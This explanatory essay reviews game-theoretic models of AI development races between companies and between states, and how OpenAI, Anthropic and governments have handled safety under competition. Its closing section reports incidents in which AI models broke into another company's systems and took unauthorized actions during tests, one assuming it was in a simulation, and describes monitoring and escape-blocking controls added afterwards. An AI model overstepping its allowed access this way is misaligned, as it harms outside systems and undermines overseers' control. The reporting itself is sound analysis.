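In a simple model, two developers race for a prize, and their payoffs are measured per unit of time. Two safe developers finish together and earn 0.5 each. An unsafe developer finishes 1.5 times as fast and always beats a safe one, but it keeps its winnings only 40% of the time, so it earns 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 on average and the safe developer earns nothing. Two unsafe developers split that 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up unsafe and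 earn 0.3 each instead of 0.5.

Two thresholds determine what happens at other levels of risk. Developers are better off if all of them are safe when

p > 1 − 1/s

which is 33% for a speed of 1.5. But safe behaviour spreads more easily than unsafe behaviour only when it pays better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

or 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, developers copy one another into unsafe work that leaves them all worse off, and regulation can help. Above 78% they learn to be careful without it. Below 33% the gain in speed is worth the risk, so a rule that slowed them down would make them poorer. Adding more developers widens the range in which regulation helps, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

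Regulation matters less if the prize is far off. Developers then depend mainly on what they earn along the way, which a setback would cost them, so careful strategies tend to win. Han and colleagues even find cases in which more risk-taking would increase average earnings.

The model's measure of welfare counts only the competitors' earnings. Its results for a short race still hold if the competitors share the setback, but they leave out harm to the public. A 30% risk may be acceptable if the worst outcome is that a company goes bankrupt, but not if the setback could kill people who had no stake in the race. The model therefore does not show that regulating AI at that level of risk would be a mistake.

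In a second paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model safe developers that can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Both responses also slow down the developer that makes them. Punishment reduces unsafe work even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender, but very effective punishment also discourages useful risk-taking when the danger is low. Rewards don't have that drawback, though they usually do less to stop unsafe work when the danger is serious. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, which protects innovation but will usually prevent less unsafe work if the risk turns out to be high.

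*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a version of this race on people. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. Each unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1, but a winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The maximum risk of this loss was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

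The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's last move: participants were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Players who were behind did take more risks, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the researchers had not planned to test it.

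In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same game. The models followed no common strategy, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. A model could recall the rules well but lose track of the score, and its choices could change when the researchers presented the same game differently. Simulations like this are therefore poor evidence of what real AI companies would do.

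### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Companies might rush because they want to beat their rivals and because they bear only part of the harm their speed could cause. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two reasons. In the paper's scenario, three companies start with AI that can automate the programming behind AI research and aim for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they reach that goal in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the one rule that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%.

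Removing only the prize for finishing first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk, but this figure depends on the order of the calculation. When Gan averages over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap. That share falls to 44% if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

These numbers describe a scenario, and the 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. Gan therefore attributes to the prize any haste that the other motives in the model can't explain, though in reality some of it might come from overconfidence.

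In Gan's model, the companies would slow down to the pace that is best for them as a group if each published its technical discoveries immediately. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would also make its rivals' AI more dangerous, including AI that the company itself would be exposed to. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information. Knowing that a rival is close behind worries a leader, but a company has no lead to defend if its rivals already know everything it does. Gan admits that real companies publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

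A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting its speed, would still leave a 54% chance of catastrophe, down from 75%.

### Where the assumptions may fail

All these models assume that a competitor has to give up some speed or power to be safer. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *ai arms race* objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to work in the real world at all. An AI assistant that ignores instructions is less safe and harder to sell. Accidents can also delay work, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe work might make the race longer. Even competitors intent on winning therefore have good reason to take some precautions.

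The trade-off between safety and speed is more realistic for precautions that customers can't see. Checking whether a model would behave differently when unmonitored may take months and add nothing to sales. Precautions like this matter most for preventing the worst danger, loss of control, so competition could make AI products more reliable without reducing that danger.

Assuming a single winner may also make the race look fiercer than it is. A company that comes second can still sell its products, and competitors could agree in advance to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose the winner must give half its profits to good causes, and companies value a donated dollar at 80% of one they keep. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.56 without the agreement.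 With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.36, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 64%. But Bova and colleagues recognize that a company with the world's most powerful AI might be able to break the agreement.

Armstrong and colleagues use a model in which AI development ends in either complete success or total disaster. Real AI systems can also fail in smaller ways, and a serious but limited accident might frighten competitors into taking more care. But they might also fix only its immediate cause and wrongly assume the rest of the system is safe.

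The hardest assumption to defend in Armstrong and colleagues' model is that competitors know the odds of catastrophe. A team in the model can choose an 80% chance of success, but no AI company can measure its chance of causing a catastrophe that precisely. If teams have to guess, the one that most underestimates the danger will tend to take the fewest precautions, so it is more likely to win. The actual risk could then be higher than any team intended. Enmity is just as hard to measure, and a team that overestimates how much its rival fears losing will cut safety more than it needs to.

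*Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out another limit of the model. Teams choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot watch a rival and respond, as companies can in a real contest that lasts for years.

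## When holding back is in a state's interest

An agreement between the United States and China to slow down would need penalties if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, but proof of each other's restraint might be enough if they are in a trust game. Observers can't tell which game the two countries are in by watching them, because rivals who distrust each other race in both.

### RAND's model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that the same choice can lead to either game. In their model, written for RAND, two equally capable countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The winner gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B, from using the technology later.

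If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country also imposes a cost, c, on both. It stands for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or a crisis between great powers. One country's average payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
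|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Against a rival that holds back, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and winning is worth A − B more than losing. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the cost:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the cost c is larger than the gain, the states are in a trust game. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. The gain is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the game becomes a trust game when c exceeds 1.6.

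| One country's payoff | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 3.4 | 1.4 |

When the cost is 1, a country gains by accelerating whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 6.6 rather than 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 rather than 3.4 if the rival accelerates. Yet both would do better if both held back, with 6 each instead of 5. When the cost is 3, accelerating against a rival that holds back lowers a country's payoff from 6 to 4.6, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that held back alone would drop from 3 to 1.4.

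A country also needs less trust in its rival when the cost, c, is higher. With these figures, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 1.6/c, which is 53% when c is 3 and 10% when c is 16.

The threshold of 1.6 depends on how much haste raises a country's chance of winning. If careful development cut that chance only from 50% to 45%, the threshold would be 0.4. If the second country did better than the first, perhaps by copying its work cheaply, there would be no prisoner's dilemma.

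### What a lone country saves by slowing down

In this model, a country always loses 1.6 by holding back while its rival accelerates. The loss is the same whether c is 1, 3 or 1,000, because both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates, and holding back alone doesn't reduce it.

The assumption fits some dangers better than others. One country's crash programme might frighten a rival into starting a war, whichever country was about to win. But if the main danger is a badly made AGI, a careful country that builds AGI first avoids that danger, and the model still counts the full harm against that country.

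Suppose instead that the cost, c, arises only when the first AGI comes from a country that accelerated. An accelerating country beats a careful one 70% of the time, so when its rival accelerates, holding back is worth 4.4 − 0.7c to a country and accelerating too is worth 6 − c. If c is above about 5.3, a country does better by holding back even if its rival is certain to accelerate.

Abraham and colleagues also recognize that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. If the cost were 3 with one country accelerating and 5 with two, a country facing an accelerating rival would get a payoff of 1.4 by holding back and 1 by joining in, so it would have a selfish reason to stay out of the race.

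### Why the threat of punishment weakens

Real governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. In one strategy, called a grim trigger, both hold back until one of them accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. But the rounds stop when somebody wins, so a country that accelerates first and wins quickly is never punished.

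Take the prisoner's dilemma above, with a cost of 1, and ignore any earnings before AGI arrives. Keeping the agreement is worth 6. Cheating is worth 6.6 if AGI arrives in that round, but only 5 if it doesn't, because the rival then starts to race as well. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, cheating is worth 5.16 on average and both countries keep the agreement. If the chance is 80%, cheating is worth 6.28. Calling the chance q, the threat is strong enough to prevent cheating when

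c > q(0.5 − x)(A − B)

which here means when q is below 62.5%. The threat of retaliation is therefore weakest when AGI seems closest.

The model keeps q constant, but Abraham and colleagues accept that q might rise as knowledge accumulates. If countries expected the agreement to collapse in a later round, they would have less reason to keep it in the round before, and the agreement could unravel backwards from there.

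Secrecy has a similar effect. If a country could accelerate unnoticed for ten rounds, each with a 10% chance of AGI, there would be a 65% chance that one country or the other built AGI before the rival responded. That is just above the 62.5% limit, so cheating would be in the country's interest.

Money earned before AGI arrives can also undermine restraint. Suppose the cost is 3, each country sticks to one pace, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, so that nine rounds pass on average before the one in which it arrives. A country that accelerates alone then has to earn only about 0.16 more per round to make up for the 1.4 it loses at the end. That is 2% of the difference between coming first and coming second, and faster companies might well earn that much more from their customers.

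In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), however, repeated play makes competition worse. The paper's model starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides sabotage each other. The prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of striking first also worsen the competition. Conditions for cooperation appear only after Root adds shared risks that build up over time.

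### When it pays to pause alone

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about a state whose rival keeps racing. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their model uses five variables and has two players, a leader and a laggard, who can each pause or race towards superintelligence.

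- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. A cost of 2 means that a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, a lead or a burst of speed is less likely to decide the race.
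- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a disaster.

A state that pauses takes every precaution but can still finish first. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

This is the contest formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues used, with 1/σ in place of their decisiveness parameter. A state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 in capability and gives up the same amount of safety.

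Armstrong and colleagues treated a disaster as no worse than a hated rival's victory, but Roussel and colleagues allow for a disaster that is much worse and find four possible "worlds". The table applies their formulas to bitter rivals (W = 1) with little technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1). The equal states each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice, while the leader in the last column is ahead by 0.2 and has an 88% chance.

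| World | What the states do | Values of C, equal states | Values of C, clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what they expect | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, and Trust is the trust game. In Safe Harmony, at least one state would pause whatever the other did, and the other prefers to pause if the first does.

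Subversion is the unusual case in which the leader pauses even though it knows the laggard will race. Suppose C is 2 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If both states race, the chance of disaster is 15%. If only the laggard races, the chance of disaster falls to under 6%, and the leader still wins 62% of the time. Pausing is worth 0.51 to the leader and racing 0.45, so it pauses. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

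Evenly matched states gain much less from pausing alone. A state that pauses while its rival keeps racing has only an 18% chance of winning, and it lowers the risk of disaster only from 15% to 12%. It would pause only if it considered a disaster almost nine times as bad as a safe win is good.

More uncertainty makes restraint easier. If σ doubles to 0.2, equal states can keep a mutual pause once C is above 0.8 instead of 1.6, and each would pause alone once C is above 2.2 instead of 8.9. A smaller winner's advantage also lowers both thresholds.

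Two of the model's simplifying assumptions favor pausing. First, it assumes that a pause eliminates the danger completely, although nobody knows whether extra time would solve alignment. Second, it ends when one state wins, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, perhaps carelessly. A careful winner would then have only postponed the danger, unless it could stop the loser.

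### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues estimate the risk of catastrophe at 15%, a figure they chose from a range of survey results and did not take from any one survey. They note that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. An older survey found a 31% chance that the results would be bad or extremely bad. Roussel and colleagues warn that such surveys are very uncertain.

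These surveys covered the dangers of advanced AI in general, but the model requires an estimate of the extra danger that comes from racing instead of pausing. That extra danger could be smaller than the general danger if even a patient developer might lose control, or larger if a race led developers to take risks that the researchers did not expect.

In the model, the 15% figure sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained. The table shows what happens to equal states when only this figure changes.

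| Danger of racing | Racer's chance of beating a state that pauses | Mutual pause stable if C is above | Pausing alone pays if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 95% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A higher risk makes a mutual pause easier to keep but a lone pause harder to justify, because in the model a more dangerous race is also a faster one. If the speed gained stays at its original level, both thresholds fall as the risk rises. At a risk of 5%, C must be above 6.8 for a mutual pause and above 32 for a lone pause. At 30%, the thresholds are 0.3 and 3.1.

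If racing adds any danger at all, a large enough C makes a pause worthwhile, so the general claim doesn't depend on the 15% figure. But which world the United States and China are in depends heavily on both that figure and C, and nobody has measured either.

### The case for and against a prisoner's dilemma

Many supporters of racing think that no realistic danger would make holding back the better choice. Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful", because a country only months behind might never catch up. The commentator Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is a poor model because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. Ash concluded that a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, and that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

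*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, answers Ash with a short calculation. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it, that side gains W with probability 1 − q and suffers a disaster costing D with probability q. Racing against a rival that holds back is therefore a mistake if

qD > (1 − q)W

or q > W/(W + D). Ash's 50% is right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is 9 times as bad, the crossover is at 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, it is at 1%.

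The value of losing to a rival does not appear in this formula, so the fear of losing can't turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma. It does mean that a state needs more confidence in its rival before holding back. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9 and the chance of doom is 20%. If losing is worth −1, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If losing is worth −5, that threshold rises to 71%.

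A commenter replied that a leader might value victory far more than this. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see winning as a chance to live almost forever, and might gamble on it even if the country should not.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under this measure, a country that pauses alone immediately loses security, and both countries cut alignment work to the minimum. The prisoner's dilemma arises because the measure omits the danger of losing control. The paper justifies this omission by arguing that defeat by a rival is immediate while misalignment is a later danger. Some officials may think this way, but the difference in timing is a poor reason to ignore the danger.

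In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) accounts for the danger of a misaligned AI and still finds that it doesn't deter either side. Suppose the prize is worth 10, releasing the AI costs 1, and the AI has an even chance of being aligned. If it is misaligned, each side suffers a harm of 20. The side that releases its AI first can expect 5 − 10 − 1 = −6, and the side that waits can expect −10. Both can expect a loss, but going first is better by 4. If the harm were 200 instead, the figures would be −96 and −100, a difference of 4 again. The harm cancels out because it is the same for both sides. Tan calls the conditions in which states release AI despite an expected loss the "suicide region", the term the Lowy Institute essay used.

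The calculation assumes that one side or the other will release the AI now. If both sides waited until the chance of alignment was 90%, the winner would expect 6 and the loser −2, an average of 2 each. Tan replies that RAND's model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his own describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. The two results are compatible, because fear of disaster can help prevent a race but may do little to stop one if neither side believes the other would wait.

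Even in Tan's model, a state can lose its reason to hurry. If the side that went second were guaranteed 40% of the prize, going first and going second would be equally good. The chance that the AI is aligned also matters, because with these figures and no sharing, releasing first stops being better once that chance falls below 10%.

### Leaders act on the payoffs they see

Even if AI is dangerous enough to make restraint the better choice, governments might still race because they don't believe in the danger. The 2025 blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that the prize for being first doesn't have to be real to start a race, because leaders "only have to" believe in it. Overfishing can turn from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game as fish stocks collapse and everyone sees the damage. AI gives no such gradual and visible warning, so evidence and argument would have to change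 leaders' minds.

The reply is right about what drives decisions, but it makes the prisoner's dilemma depend on current opinion, which can change. Roussel and colleagues argue that opinion is already changing. They cite the more than 30,000 people who signed a 2023 call to pause the largest AI experiments, the 28 countries that acknowledged catastrophic risks at a summit that November, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order more than a year before their paper appeared, and petitions show what researchers and the public fear, not what a president would do. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, they accept that the major powers still seem to consider racing worth the risk.

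Greater alarm might even speed up the race. Tan points out that a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra incentive to go first. This incentive equals D(π₁ − π₂), where D is the cost of a disaster and π₁ and π₂ are the chances that its own AI and its rival's would be aligned. If a state puts these chances at 50% and 40%, its extra incentive is 2 when a disaster would cost 20, and 20 when it would cost 200. The leaders most afraid of AI may therefore be the most eager to build it first, provided they think they are the careful ones. Amodei, for example, trusts American companies to avoid alignment risks that he thinks Chinese projects would take.

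The two governments may also disagree about the danger. In RAND's example, suppose Washington puts it at 1 and Beijing puts it at 3. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing's payoff is then 3 if it races and 1.4 if it holds back, so it races too. If Washington later agreed with Beijing, both would prefer mutual restraint, but Beijing would keep racing until it learned of the change and believed it.

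### What would show which game it is

Some of the missing information is about technology. If followers can match each new AI system within months and at low cost, coming second is not much worse than coming first. In RAND's example, raising the second country's payoff from 2 to 8 lowers the threshold for stable restraint from 1.6 to 0.4, so even a modest danger would be enough. Developers' records could show how much time they save by skipping safety work, and comparisons of hurried and careful systems could show how much danger that adds. RAND's model and Roussel and colleagues' model differ most on whether one careful country makes the world safer while another races, so evidence on that question is especially important.

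A serious but limited accident would provide some of this evidence. Tan expects such warnings to fail because the winner would still take everything. In his model, they fail unless the accident convinces leaders that their own AI is very unlikely to work as intended.

Information about governments is harder to get, since public calls for restraint reveal little. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to continue. Talks could help most if each side explained what it expects to happen if it lost control, and what proof of the other's restraint it would need.

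A government's reaction to such proof would reveal more than its statements. A state in a trust game would slow down too if it learned that its rival had done so, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would use the news to get ahead. The leading country could test this with a visible delay short enough not to seriously harm its position. If the laggard kept going, the result would be ambiguous, because it might doubt that the delay was real or might see a chance to catch up.

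## What AI developers have done under competition

The formal models predict that competitors will take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. AI companies' conduct is a rough test of that prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety policies to account for what rivals might do, and governments have added to the pressure. But in 2026 several developers accepted delays or weaker products for safety.

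A company's own explanation doesn't settle whether competition caused a decision. A company that drops a safety rule because it is expensive can blame its rivals, and one that shortens a test to win customers is unlikely to say so. Settling the question would require comparing the same company with and without close rivals, which nobody can do, though a few cases come close.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

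OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 version sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the danger. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place even while developing one.

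Under an exception in a short section on "marginal risk", if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. OpenAI's reason is that the rival's system would already have made the world more dangerous, so its own safeguards could do less good. For example, if 100 people want to make a biological weapon and a rival's unprotected model already gives 80 of them all the help they need, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model could stop at most the other 20.

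Under the conditions OpenAI set for the exception, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". This last condition stops OpenAI from undercutting its rival, as teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but still lets it lower its safeguards nearly to a careless rival's level. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one could determine how far all the others lowered their safeguards.

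Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it doesn't have to announce that a rival's model was the deciding factor.

The clause drew immediate criticism, and Fortune (2025) asked Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, for a response. But the clause is only a permission. It shows that OpenAI expects competition to put pressure on its safeguards, not that the company has weakened any. Not every change in the new version concerned rivals. OpenAI also stopped covering political persuasion and similar risks, which it said don't meet its definition of severe harm.

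### Shorter tests and late reports

The Decoder noted that the new framework came out shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. That month, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with a new model, o3, while one person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure.

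OpenAI spent longer testing GPT-4, when it had a clear lead, than testing o3, when it had several strong rivals. Comparing the two is a fairly good way to judge whether competition shortens testing, but other things had also changed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI (2025) explained that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. A modest update may need less testing than an entirely new model, and automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks.

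Competition might still have caused the faster schedule that made automated tests necessary. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare updates of similar size, some released just after a rival's launch and others in quieter months. If testing took ten days after a rival's launch and twenty in quieter months, competition would be the likely reason. Companies rarely publish the dates needed for this comparison.

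Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety report until some weeks later. Before the report came out, Google told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental. People outside the company could therefore use the model before they could check how Google had tested it, though the delay doesn't mean that Google skipped the tests.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

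Anthropic had made a stronger promise than OpenAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a 2023 commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

Anthropic replaced its earlier policy on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. The company described a "collective action problem" and argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time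 that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

For some dangers, Anthropic's own commitments hardly differ from what it recommends for the whole industry. It expects to meet its recommendation for models that could help people with basic training make known biological weapons. The two differ more for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic wants developers of such AI to make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not steal and misuse a model, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and regular public reports, but no particular level of safety. Its commitments are therefore weakest for the AI most likely to lead to an intelligence explosion, and with it loss of control.

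An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
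| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic would behave much like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer that is only as safe as its lead allows. In the second, it would behave like a player in a trust game who holds back if the others do. But it would need strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were five competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all five did would be only about 33%.

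These situations are no longer remote. In autumn 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The current version of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors.

Competition was not the only reason for the change, and Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) described three other difficulties. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove they were dangerous, and laboratory studies took so long that better models were available before the results came in. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the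 safeguards it might need were beyond any single company. A RAND report had found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

A company with no rivals would also face the first and last of these difficulties, but it could wait until the tests and the security improved. Waiting is a disadvantage mainly when someone else might get ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced the company to adopt very costly measures or even pause. That incentive grows with the number of close competitors. So competition was probably a necessary part of the decision, though a company that only wanted to keep selling its products might have done the same.

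In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A promise to hold back can reassure a rival only if the rival believes it will be kept even when keeping it becomes a serious disadvantage, and Anthropic dropped this one before it was tested. But Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. These reports could give competitors better evidence about its safety than the old promise did.

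### Pressure from governments

Governments can penalize a company for caution even when it is not worried about its rivals. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security.

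Courts have disagreed about designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

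The arms race may have contributed to this dispute, since a government that wants the best military AI has little patience with a supplier's conditions, but there are other possible explanations. The Pentagon might object to a contractor choosing its missions even if China had no AI, and the California court saw a wish to punish a critic. The dispute was also about how the military may use a model, not how carefully Anthropic had tested it, so it bears on safety less directly. A developer needs to be able to change or restrict a model after delivery in order to correct one that turns out to be unsafe, and the appeals court treated that ability as a danger.

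The dispute may have had its largest effect on other companies. A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic might decide not to ask for similar limits, and outsiders would not know it had considered them. Counting only the companies that got into trouble therefore understates the pressure.

Officials also use China as a reason not to regulate developers. When the New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance in a May 2025 interview whether the government could pause AI if it had to, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. In early November 2026, President Trump told reporters that he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

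This argument also affects the companies' own policies. When Anthropic explained why it had dropped its unilateral promise, it complained that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth and that Washington had made little progress on safety. Without a federal law holding every developer to the same standard, a careful company put itself at a disadvantage to its competitors.

The Trump administration might have opposed regulation even without competition from China. California and New York face the same competition, yet both have passed laws that make developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, so fear of China has not prevented all regulation. But these laws require plans and disclosure and would do little to slow developers down, so we can't tell from them what would happen to a stricter proposal.

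### Training pauses after the summer's accidents

In the summer of 2026, both leading American AI companies paused some of their training, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model kept assuming it was in a simulation even after it encountered evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

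Both companies also added controls. OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and stop the model automatically if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test.

The accidents explain the timing of the pauses better than competition does, since the race was as close in August as it had been in June. This also fits the idea that a serious but limited accident can frighten competitors into taking more care. Yet competition may have influenced how long the pauses lasted. Nolan observes that each company wanted to look more attentive to safety than the other without slowing down enough to lose customers. Both were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to reassure investors.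 Because the two pauses came close together, neither company fell far behind the other.

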